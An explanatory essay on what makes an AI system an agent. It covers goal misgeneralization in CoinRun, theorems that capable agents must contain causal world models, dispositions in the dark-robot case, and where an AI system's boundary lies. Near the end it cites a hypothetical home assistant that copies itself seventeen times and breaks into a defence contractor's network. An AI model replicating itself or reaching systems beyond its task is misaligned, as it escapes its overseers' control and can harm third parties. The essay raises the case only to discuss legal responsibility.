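The mouse example has only one candidate goal. In practice, several goals may fit everything a system has done so far, and an observer may need to change the environment to tell them apart.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an early demonstration. The researchers trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The computer-generated training levels varied widely in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else was rewarded. The network learned to play well from the pixels on the screen. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still made its way competently to the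 end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

In the training levels, a player who wanted the coin and a player who wanted to go right would have acted the same way and earned the same reward, so neither an observer nor the training process could have told them apart. Varying the obstacles didn't help, because the coin was still always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the network missed it much less often.

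Moving the coin ruled out one goal but did not establish what the network was pursuing. It might have been heading for the tall wall at the end, though further tests supported the idea that it was going right. Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which left open whether the colour or the shape mattered. When they made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

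Other researchers confirmed the CoinRun result. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough to make the network go for coins anywhere. In a retest, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained with the coin always at the end got it in 59.13% of the test levels, but a program that chose randomly between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. The network's success is therefore little evidence that it wanted the coin. Like the rock in the pipe, it often succeeded by accident, and it may have done slightly better than the random program only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

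*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a different remedy, which is to train a system to minimise its largest regret. Regret is the amount by which the system's expected result falls short of the best possible one. Standard training maximises the average reward, so a few levels in which the coin is somewhere unusual have little effect. Minimising the largest regret gives those levels much more weight. In experiments, this made networks less likely to pursue the wrong goal, but did not always prevent it.

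Langosco and colleagues consider the network goal-directed because agent explanations fit its behaviour better than device explanations. Kenton and colleagues would generally not call such a network an agent by itself, because its policy stops changing when training ends. But both sides can accept that moving the coin was a better test of what the network was pursuing than watching it play more of the original levels.

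### What a system must know to adapt well

A system may change its policy when its environment changes and still choose badly. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any system with low enough regret under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. Such a model includes what would happen if somebody intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together. For example, it would capture that a falling barometer often precedes a storm and that moving the needle by hand won't cause one.

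The theorem concerns a system that observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. It assumes that the decision does not affect anything in the environment that the payoff depends on, which is true of diagnosing an illness but not of steering a car. It also assumes that the best decision depends on what the environment is like, because otherwise the system would not need to know anything about it.

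The system must adapt to a very wide range of changes. An experimenter may fix any environmental variable at any value, shift or relabel its values, or choose at random between such changes. The system knows which change has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the system to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor must judge the patients' risks without experimenting on them, which requires knowing how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other.

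The proof depends on finding the point where the best decision changes. For example, suppose a forecaster must decide whether to issue a flood warning. The forecaster scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Heavy rain causes a flood with probability 0.8, but an observer doesn't know this and can only see the forecaster's decisions.

The observer tells the forecaster that there will be heavy rain with probability *r*, and that otherwise a barrier will prevent any flood. The probability of a flood is then 0.8*r*, so the forecaster should issue a warning if 0.8*r* is more than 0.5, that is, if *r* is more than 0.625. By trying different values of *r*, the observer can find where the warnings start. Dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives 0.8, the probability the observer was looking for.

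The observer can use a similar lottery to find the probability of a flood without heavy rain. If that probability is 0.1, the observer can conclude that rain affects flooding. Richens and Everitt show how to repeat this for every variable that influences the payoff and so recover the whole causal model. The method works for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average.

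If the forecaster is good but not perfect, the observer recovers an approximate model. If the forecaster's regret is never more than 0.05, the switch may come anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656, so the observer's estimate of the probability will be between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it, and that weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove, conversely, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out policies with low regret.

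The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most systems people call agents, including the mouse. But Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without this assumption. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

### From new environments to new goals

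In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result about systems that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the system can observe them fully and get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions don't change over time. A goal can be a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

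Suppose that for every goal up to depth *n*, the system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then work out from its policy the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a robot has the mouse's 0.75 chance of moving in the direction it steps, and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.068 for a depth of 101 and 0.007 for a depth of 10,001. So a system that can carry out long plans must contain accurate information about its environment, even if it fails fairly often.

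The proof again relies on finding where the robot's choice switches. The observer gives the robot two ways to succeed. In a hundred attempts, its steps must take it in the intended direction either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The robot must commit to one of these options with its first action. If *k* is 10, it should choose "more than *k*", and if *k* is 95, it should choose "at most *k*". The best choice changes when *k* reaches 75, so the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.75.

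Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on a system they had trained in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The system failed completely on some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the system became able to pursue longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to a system that pursues only immediate results. To choose a single step, the mouse needs to know that right is better than left, but not that the chances are 70% and 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from the policy of a system that is perfect only at one-step goals.

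Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two things always change together, a system can use that pattern to plan without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know which is the cause if somebody might intervene on one of them.

Later work removed some of the restrictions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to systems that choose partly at random and environments they can't fully observe. A system therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising, although the model an observer can recover from it is less accurate. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers systems that aren't told which environment they are in. Such a system has to infer this from what happens to it, so it must keep the relevant information in memory.

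### From environments to internal structure

The theorems draw a conclusion about what is inside a system from the requirement that it do well when its environment changes. To do well after every change, the system must make the right choice in each case. The causal facts about its environment can be inferred from these choices taken together. Whatever produces the choices must therefore contain those facts in some form, however the system was built or trained.

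This conclusion is stronger than Biehl and Virgo's, since their test requires only that a machine's beliefs be consistent. A system that satisfies the theorems must be approximately right about its actual environment, or it would choose badly there.

The theorems also give some mathematical support to Dennett's claim that fitting an environment closely puts demands on a system's internal structure. An older result, from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, is often quoted as proving that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, but Richens and Everitt point out that it shows only that there is a best regulator that always responds to a given state in the same way. That response could be the same for every state, so even the rock in the pipe meets this condition.

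However, a system can contain information without being organised in any particular way. The gigantic table of responses that could meet Dennett's criterion could also meet the conditions of the theorems, although no part of it would stand for rain or floods and it would not plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a policy encodes a model, not that the system uses one. Someone who thinks that agents must have beliefs, or must sustain themselves as a bacterium does, could accept the theorems and still deny that every system they apply to is an agent.

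Having a model also doesn't make something an agent. A program that only predicts floods might contain an excellent causal model without pursuing anything. The theorems assume that the system has a goal or a payoff, because regret is undefined without one. They show what a very capable agent would have to know, but don't explain what makes it an agent.

### Optimising systems and success in many environments

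Kenton and colleagues compare their definition with one that Flint proposed in 2020. Flint calls part of the universe an optimising system if it "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". A marble in a bowl seems to fit, because it rolls back to the bottom if someone pushes it up the side. A thermostat with its heater and room also seems to fit, because the room's temperature returns to between 19 and 21 °C after someone has opened a window.

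Flint's definition concerns whether a system returns to its target after a disturbance, while the adaptation definition concerns whether a policy changes when actions have different effects. If someone turns the bowl upside down, the marble rolls away and does not take another route to the centre. If the heater starts cooling the room, the thermostat keeps it running as the room gets colder.

Kenton and colleagues also object that Flint does not say which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggests that one should be able to redirect an agent towards a different target. Kenton and colleagues reply that this doesn't identify the agent, because changing almost any part of a system affects where it ends up. In the mouse example, changing the ice affects the outcome just as changing the mouse does.

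One can also define an agent as a system that pursues a goal effectively in a wide variety of environments that it doesn't know in advance. This definition requires success, not just adaptation. A mouse that switched sides whenever the cheese moved, but always to the side with less chance of cheese, would adapt without succeeding at getting cheese. It would succeed if we took its goal to be avoiding cheese, so we have to decide which goal to consider before we can apply the definition.

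Defining agency by success has the advantage that we don't have to decide whether a system's policy has changed. Suppose a thermostat has two wires, one for heating and one for cooling. Once installed, it tries each wire, records which one warms the room and uses them accordingly. It works whichever way the electrician connects the wires, but its complete rule, including the instruction to try both first, is always the same. Whether its policy adapts depends on whether "policy" means this complete rule or only what the thermostat does after its trial. The same question applies to the mouse, whose way of learning may stay the same while its choices change. Kenton and colleagues measure the mouse's policy after it has finished learning, and by that standard the thermostat adapts too.

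However, someone still has to decide how many environments are enough, and the choice of goal can reverse the conclusion. Once the coin could be anywhere, the original CoinRun network did little better at reaching it than random rightward moves, but it remained competent at reaching the right-hand end of the level wherever the coin was.

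## Whether an unsuitable environment removes agency or only hides it

A system that adapts to many changes in its environment may still be unable to cope with others. A robot whose only sensors are cameras can do nothing useful in the dark, and Franklin and Graesser conclude that it is not an agent there. But nothing inside the robot has changed, so one could also say that it is still an agent but can't do anything useful until the light comes back on.

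### The argument about the robot

Franklin and Graesser state their conclusion in a sentence, but their definition of an agent supplies the missing steps:

1. An agent senses its environment and acts in ways that can affect what it senses later.
2. The robot can sense only by means of light.
3. There is no light in its environment.
4. So the robot senses nothing there, and nothing it does can affect what it senses later.
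5. So the robot is not an agent in that environment.

The third step must mean that the robot can't reach any light. If an open door led to a lit corridor, the robot might bump its way out, and its actions would then affect what it saw. Its empowerment, which measures how much its actions can affect its later sensor readings, would be 0 over a single move. But if some series of ten moves led to the corridor and another left the robot in the dark, its empowerment over ten moves would be at least 1 bit.

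The first step is more controversial, because "senses" and "acts" can describe what something is doing now or what it is able to do. Franklin and Graesser themselves start from the idea that an agent is "one who acts, or who can act". People do little while asleep, but hardly anyone thinks they stop being agents. Similarly, a pianist in a house without a piano can still play the piano, in one sense of "can". If an agent only needs this kind of ability to sense and act, the argument fails, because the robot still has that ability in the dark.

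The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on agency defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. In these terms, the robot could be an agent that is not exercising any agency, but only if its capacity to act survives in the dark. Some capacities do disappear. Franklin and Graesser mention the sea squirt, which acts during only part of its life. The larva swims, while the adult fixes itself to a surface and loses much of its nervous system.

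### Two senses of "can"

Philosophers distinguish general from specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. Her training gave her the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability, which requires everything she needs for a serve to be in place. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) quotes the philosopher Alfred Mele, who wrote that he was able to golf but not just then, because his office was too small to house a golf course.

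The robot in the dark likewise keeps its general capacity to sense and act but is no longer in a position to use it. Franklin and Graesser's argument succeeds if agency requires being in that position, but fails if the general capacity is enough.

It would be circular to reply that the robot must be an agent because it has general abilities, because only agents have abilities as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word. We therefore need a notion that also applies to things that clearly aren't agents, such as glasses and keys.

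### Finks and masks

A disposition is a property that concerns what something would do under certain conditions. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest definition, something is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis accepts that C. B. Martin refuted this definition.

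The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes Martin's counterexample, a dead electrical wire attached to a device. The device detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and immediately makes the wire live. The wire would therefore conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but until then it is dead. Working in reverse, the device would make a live wire go dead just before anything touched it. Martin called such a device a fink. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives a more ordinary example, in which someone is ready to douse a flammable object in water before it can catch fire. The object is flammable until the water reaches it, though it would never burn.

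A fink changes the disposition, while a mask leaves it in place and blocks its effect. A fragile glass wrapped in enough packing material won't break when struck, but it is as brittle as before. Bird (2004) calls masks "antidotes". A poison is still poisonous when the person who swallows it has taken an antidote.

If a thing's dispositions depend only on its internal properties and the laws of nature, the packed glass must be fragile, because an identical unpacked glass is fragile. By the same argument, the robot in the dark must have all the dispositions of an identical robot in a lit room.

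A robot in the dark is more like a glass that nobody has struck than a glass wrapped in packing material. Packing blocks the effect of a blow, but in the dark nothing reaches the robot's cameras. Bolting the robot to the floor in good light would be closer to packing it. Whether in the dark or bolted down, the robot seems to keep its capacity. A fink would be a circuit that erased the robot's software as soon as light reached the cameras. In the dark, a robot with this circuit would have everything it needed except light, but turning on the light would not get it working again.

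According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen think that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. They could likewise say that the robot in the dark is no longer disposed to tidy a room on request, but is still disposed to tidy it on request if the light is on. They agree with their opponents about what the glass and the robot would do, but disagree about which of the two dispositions we mean by "fragile", and the same question arises about "agent".

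### Dispositions that depend on surroundings

In 1980, Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that if someone replaced the lock on his front door, his key would lose its disposition to open that door, though the key itself hadn't changed. One can reply that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and that it still is. But in 2003, Jennifer McKitrick argued that this reply fails and that many dispositions depend partly on a thing's surroundings. Her examples include weight and vulnerability. The same person presses down much less on a bathroom scale on the Moon than on Earth, and a town can become less vulnerable when an ally stations an army nearby.

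The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with McKitrick. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park 2017) objects that we think a thing would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. This is plausible for a glass, but much less so for a key's power to open a particular door, because that door would not exist.

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) apply a similar idea to intelligence, which they define as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto slowly reaches a museum in Manhattan by wandering along the regular grid of streets. Notto gets there faster using a notebook. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the disposition to navigate belongs to a person and their surroundings together.

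Their conclusion doesn't carry over directly to agency. They propose that an agent is, at a minimum, a policy and the apparatus that implements it. Wotto still has both in the woods, and so does the robot in the dark. By their definition, the robot would lose its intelligence at the task when it lost the light, but it would still be an agent.

### Is agency more like fragility or like the key's power?

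We can call a town vulnerable without mentioning an enemy, even though its vulnerability depends on its surroundings. We can also call a robot an agent without mentioning a room, whereas we have to mention a door to describe what Shoemaker's key lost. This difference doesn't show that agency, like fragility, is independent of a thing's surroundings.

A better reason to compare agency with fragility is that it helps explain why a robot that relies on a lamp can be an agent, while a payroll program that relies on a second program to correct its figures can't. In Lewis's example of a mimic, a Hater of Styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish that he hears someone strike. A dish near him would break if struck, but it isn't fragile, because he does the breaking. Similarly, the second program does the correcting, so correct figures don't show that the payroll program has a hidden capacity for agency.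 The lamp only lets the robot see, and the robot still has to work out where to put things. The difference is one of degree, though, because a lamp that lit up only the place where the next box belonged would partly work that out for the robot.

The comparison with the key has a different advantage. It addresses what a system can do now, which is often what we want to know. The philosopher Randolph Clarke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a related point about people. If something would prevent me from acting if I tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then it isn't up to me whether I exercise my capacity to act, even if I have one. Similarly, someone who needs a room tidied tonight needs to know whether there will be enough light, as well as whether the robot can tidy.

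It is consistent to say that the robot has kept one property and lost the other. But the property it has kept explains more, because it accounts for why the robot starts work when the light comes on and a rock in the same room does not. That property is therefore the better candidate for what we mean by agency, although either choice has awkward consequences.

### Three hard cases

If agency is like the key's power, a lamp flickering five times a second would end and restore the robot's agency 300 times a minute. Franklin and Graesser could reply that this is no stranger than a man becoming an uncle without noticing, since in both cases only a relation changes. They could also point out that an agent acts "over time", so we should judge the robot over minutes instead of fractions of a second.

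If agency is like fragility, the robot remains an agent even if it never encounters light again. Defenders of this view can accept that, since a glass that lies forever at the bottom of the sea is still fragile. They can also limit the view to environments that the laws of nature allow, which would exclude a robot whose only sensor responded to a physically impossible kind of radiation.

A fully paralysed person is a harder case for the comparison with the key. Suppose a patient is awake and can hear, but cannot move even her eyes. Nothing she does can affect what she hears next, so she no longer seems to be an agent. One reply is that she can still act mentally, for example by planning a letter, and that each thought affects the next. But then a disconnected program that keeps notes for itself may also be an agent. Another reply is to accept that she is not an agent, but insist that this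 has no bearing on how to treat her, because she still has feelings and wishes.

Her case gives the other side less clear support if we consider her whole body. Her paralysis is then an internal change, unlike the packing around a glass, and she has lost the capacity to move. Kagan and colleagues avoid this result by considering the brain and treating the body as its interface with the world. They say that the brain's capacity for agency is not reduced when the body cannot carry out the actions the brain intends.

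Kittle quotes a real case that gives them some support. A doctor was shocked to learn that a patient whose hands were almost useless could write, using a special wand and a very sensitive keyboard. The patient chose the words, and the equipment let her type them. Someone who compares agency to the key's power would have to say that a device that could read a fully paralysed person's intentions made that person an agent again.

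The last case is a program that receives pictures from a warehouse and sends commands to an unplugged robotic arm. If agency is like the key's power, the program is not an agent. That sounds reasonable, but defenders of this view must explain what will happen when someone plugs the arm back in. They can answer that the program would then become an agent, and that we can say so in advance.

If agency is a disposition like fragility, the unplugged program is still an agent, but it is hard to say which connections would reveal its capacity. Its commands are just numbers, and their effect depends on what they are connected to. They would scatter the boxes if someone wired the arm backwards, while a sufficiently sophisticated converter could turn a payroll program's output into skilful movements. The natural reply is that such a converter only makes the payroll program look capable, because the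 converter, unlike an ordinary cable, would need information about where the boxes were and where they should go. Other converters would supply only part of the skill, and there may be no definite answer about whether they reveal a program's capacity or merely mimic one.

### What follows for evidence

If a capacity can exist without showing, failure in a single environment may be very weak evidence that the capacity is missing. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a robot can sort boxes. In good light, a robot with this capacity puts a box in the correct corner 90% of the time, while one without it does so by luck 5% of the time. If the robot fails in good light, the probability that it has the capacity falls to about 10%. If it fails in the dark, where robots always fail whether or not they have the capacity, the probability stays at 50%. If it fails and we think the light was equally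 likely to be on or off, the probability falls to about 36%.

Success can also be misleading. In good light, one success raises the probability to about 95%. But if the floor slopes so that the box ends up in the correct corner 80% of the time even when the robot can't sort boxes, one success raises the probability only to about 53%.

Researchers have made the first kind of mistake with animals. Barack and Jaegle note that many experiments failed to find sophisticated thinking in animals because the cues and conditions differed greatly from those in the animals' natural surroundings. The second kind of mistake can happen even without a helpful environment, as in the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime.

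Even several tests can miss an ability that depends on narrow conditions. Kittle imagines four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, which we can assume is neither heavy metal nor classical. Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music.

| Test condition | Marvin | Mary | Marty | Margot |
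|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Marvin's song | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A heavy metal track | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| A classical piece | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

An experimenter who tested them only in silence would conclude that none had the ability. One who tested them only with a classical piece would think that Marty and Margot had the same ability and that the others had none. Tests across environments can therefore show the range of environments in which a capacity works, as well as whether it exists.

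An experimenter can separate a system's contribution from that of its surroundings by testing the same robot on sloping and level floors, and by putting other objects on the same slope. If a rock on the slope pushes a box into a corner as often as the robot does, the robot deserves little credit.

On Romy Jaster's account of abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, someone has the ability to do something if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. A larger set of tests might measure that proportion. If a robot sorts the boxes in all of 20 rooms chosen at random from a range of buildings, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed in at least 86% of the rooms in that range, but we can't draw the same conclusion about rooms outside it. Jaster's account also assumes that the system has intentions,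 so a high success rate alone can't show that a robot is an agent.

No number of failures can prove that a system lacks a capacity in every environment, because it might succeed in one that has not been tried. Examining the system itself can sometimes show this. If it has only one possible output, for example, no environment will enable it to choose between actions.

Tests also cannot decide whether agency is like fragility or like the key's power, because either way the robot will fail in the dark and succeed in the light. If it works as soon as the light returns, without repairs or retraining, we can infer that the darkness did no lasting damage to its internal structure, but whether it was an agent in the dark depends on what agency is.

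A test may also create the capacity it is meant to detect, as Martin's device makes a dead wire live when something is about to touch it. A robot that learns during its trials might be unable to sort boxes at the start but able to by the end. An experimenter can find out what the robot could do beforehand by switching off its learning or starting each trial with a fresh copy.

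## Where an AI system ends and its environment begins

A robot's casing usually makes clear what belongs to the robot and what belongs to its surroundings, but an AI system made of a language model, a harness and some files has no casing. The system's environment is whatever lies outside it, so anyone who thinks the system is an agent in one environment but not in another must first decide where the system ends.

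### A stick, a notebook and a memory file

The boundary can be unclear even for people. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. If the person is feeling their way across a dark room, we might count the stick as part of what senses the floor. If they are examining the stick, it is something they sense. The person's inputs are the bumps that the stick's tip meets if the stick is inside the boundary, and the pressures of its handle on their palm if it is outside.

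In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about memory. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it is a constant in his life, he can easily get information from it, and he automatically trusts what he reads there.

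Many language models now have something like Otto's notebook. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how developers get around these limits by keeping a lasting record outside the model. In a simple case, the record is a text file. The harness adds notes to it and copies the relevant ones into later prompts. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this kind of storage to the notebook.

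Whether a memory file is part of an AI system can determine whether the system is an agent. Bent, for example, requires an agent to keep a record of its environment's state between interactions. A system that stores this record in a memory file meets the requirement if the file is part of the system. If the file is part of the environment, the system starts afresh each time and finds the record there, so it fails the requirement.

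Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn Clark and Chalmers's conditions into an engineering test. They argue that a store is eligible to be part of an agent's working memory if reading it is quick compared with a step of reasoning. A language model takes about a second per step, while reading a store takes about 100 microseconds within the same process and about 110 milliseconds over a network. An eligible store becomes part of working memory only if the harness makes the agent consult it and act on what it finds. In one of their experiments, agents saved up to 17 items in a very fast store but read it only once per run, so Khan and Lipizzi do not count that store as working memory.

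The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to arguments of this kind. They argue that something can be closely connected to thinking without being part of it. Khan and Lipizzi accept that no measurement of speed can refute this objection. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that whatever does the job of working memory is working memory. Someone who rejects that assumption can hold that even the file an AI system accesses fastest is outside the system.

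### The argument that agency is frame-dependent

Abel and colleagues argue that the boundary is only one of four choices an observer has to make. They start from the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but count adaptivity separately from having a goal. An agent must therefore have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. In their view, each of these properties depends on a choice, and they call the four choices together a frame.

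In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that plays a video game from pictures of the screen. A preliminary step shrinks each picture before the program decides what to do. The program plays in exactly the same way whether we treat this step as part of the program or as part of its environment, but the choice changes many of the quantities that researchers use to describe the program.

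For example, a program faces one of two situations, A or B, with equal probability. Its only available action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The program ignores the difference between the situations and predicts a reward of 0.5 in both.

If the boundary puts the loss of this difference in the environment, the program only ever faces one situation. Its average reward there is 0.5, so its prediction is correct, and a standard theorem guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.5. If the program receives A or B and then ignores which one it is, its prediction is wrong by 0.5 every time. The same theorem now subtracts a penalty for the error and guarantees only

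0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

This guarantee is true but useless, because the reward is never below 0. The program earns 0.5 on average wherever we draw the boundary.

The best possible policy can change too. Suppose we add an action that earns 0 in A and 1 in B. A policy that can act differently in A and B can then earn 1 every time, while one that cannot will average 0.5. According to Jiang, the average reward of a given policy from the start of a task does not depend on the boundary, because we can measure it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. But none of these quantities is agency, so while Jiang's results show that moving an agent's boundary may change how we describe it, they do not show that it may stop being an agent.

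Abel and colleagues explain what it means to be the source of an action by contrasting a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. They then cite Kenton and colleagues, whose method for finding decisions gives results that depend on which variables a modeller includes. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer and a manufacturer builds the thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the goal is to get a particular kind of thermometer.

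The thermometer example supports a weaker claim than the one Abel and colleagues make, which is that one plausible choice of variables may reveal an agent where another shows none. All three models in the example contain a decision, and only its location or its goal changes. Kenton and colleagues do say that a coarser or finer choice of variables may affect whether their method finds an agent at all, but the example does not show this.

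In discussing goals, Abel and colleagues cite a result from research on inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no action is better than any other, so any behaviour is optimal. An observer therefore cannot rule out, from behaviour alone, that a system's reward is always zero. A rock's behaviour is likewise consistent with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's requirement that attributing the goal be useful.

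For adaptivity, they cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. They also cite a 2023 theorem by Abel and others, which implies that whether a policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one considers meaningful. A policy that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the response to the same input has to change.

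Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame because the properties that make it up do. This does not strictly follow. If a system had a goal only when we drew a narrow boundary around it, and were adaptive only when we drew a wide one, both properties would depend on the frame, but the system would not be an agent in any frame. Other systems, such as people, may be agents in every frame anyone would seriously use.

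Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical. They "stop short of presenting a rigorous mathematical definition of reference frames" and of formally proving that agency depends on them. They think the necessary pieces already exist but leave both tasks to later work.

### Who chooses the coffee supplier?

Moving the boundary between an AI system and its environment can change which part of the system counts as choosing. In a hypothetical example, a language model orders coffee for an office every week from one of two suppliers, Hill or Vale. It normally orders from the supplier named in its memory file.

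A routine in the harness tries each of the two names in the file for a week and keeps the one that led to the lower bill. If the bills are the same, it keeps Hill. It repeats the trial whenever something changes. The table shows the result after each trial.

| Weekly price (Hill, Vale) | What the model does | Name in the file | Order | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £80, £100 | Orders from the named supplier | Hill | Hill | £80 |
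| £120, £100 | Orders from the named supplier | Vale | Vale | £100 |
| £80, £100 | Orders from the other supplier | Vale | Hill | £80 |
| £80, £100 | Always orders from Hill | Hill | Hill | £80 |
| £120, £100 | Always orders from Hill | Hill | Hill | £120 |

If we draw the boundary around the model alone, its input is a supplier's name and its output is an order. When Hill raises its price to £120, the model's policy stays the same, because it still orders from whichever supplier is named in the file. The model therefore does not choose the supplier, according to the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues.

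The routine changes the name in the file when the prices change, and also when the model starts ordering from the supplier that the file does not name. If the model always orders from Hill, whichever supplier the file names, the name has no effect on the bill and the routine stops responding to prices. The routine therefore changes the name for its effect on the bill. If we draw the boundary around the routine and the file, the model is part of their environment, just as the ice is part of the mouse's environment.

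Now suppose we draw the boundary around all three, while the prices, the file and the model's behaviour stay the same. The name in the file is then internal to the system, and an outside observer sees only orders and bills. When Hill raises its price, the system switches to Vale, so the order now counts as the decision, and the whole system makes it.

These verdicts are compatible. The larger system chooses the supplier even though the model does not, just as a company can sign a contract that its receptionist did not. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and admit that drawing a boundary may differ from the other choices, because it determines which system we are asking about. They therefore base their argument on all four properties.

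### Is the choice of a frame arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary. But a choice is not arbitrary merely because there are several options. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Someone who wants to know when the passenger will arrive has to use the speed relative to the track.

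Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, show how the purpose of drawing a boundary around an AI system can narrow the options for where to draw it. They imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. With help from other AI systems, the copies connect the house to a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies might be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. To hold a person responsible, a court needs to trace the action to whoever was in charge of the system that took it. Arbel and colleagues argue that to deter the AI systems themselves, the law has to group them by their goals, because penalising a system with different goals would not deter the one that acted.

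Some frames are worse than others. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include only variables that they know how to measure and change, and to choose them so that no value of one variable rules out a value of another by definition. They discuss a learning system made up of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor aims to follow the critic's advice and the critic aims to predict correctly. A coarser model contains one agent, which aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate, but they reject a model in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

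The other two properties leave less room for arbitrary choices than they seem to. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so it predicts none, which is a good reason not to attribute it to a system. The two standards of adaptivity are better understood as two meanings of the word, a change in output and a change in the response to the same input. Once we say which we mean, we no longer get to choose whether a system is adaptive. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* takes a similar position on its own definition of an agent. The definition requires several choices about what to measure and over what period, but the paper treats them as part of the question and compares only systems for which the choices are the same.

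None of this singles out one correct frame. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that one could choose the frame with the greatest predictive or explanatory power. Two frames might do equally well, or do well for different purposes, which would leave the choice open within limits.

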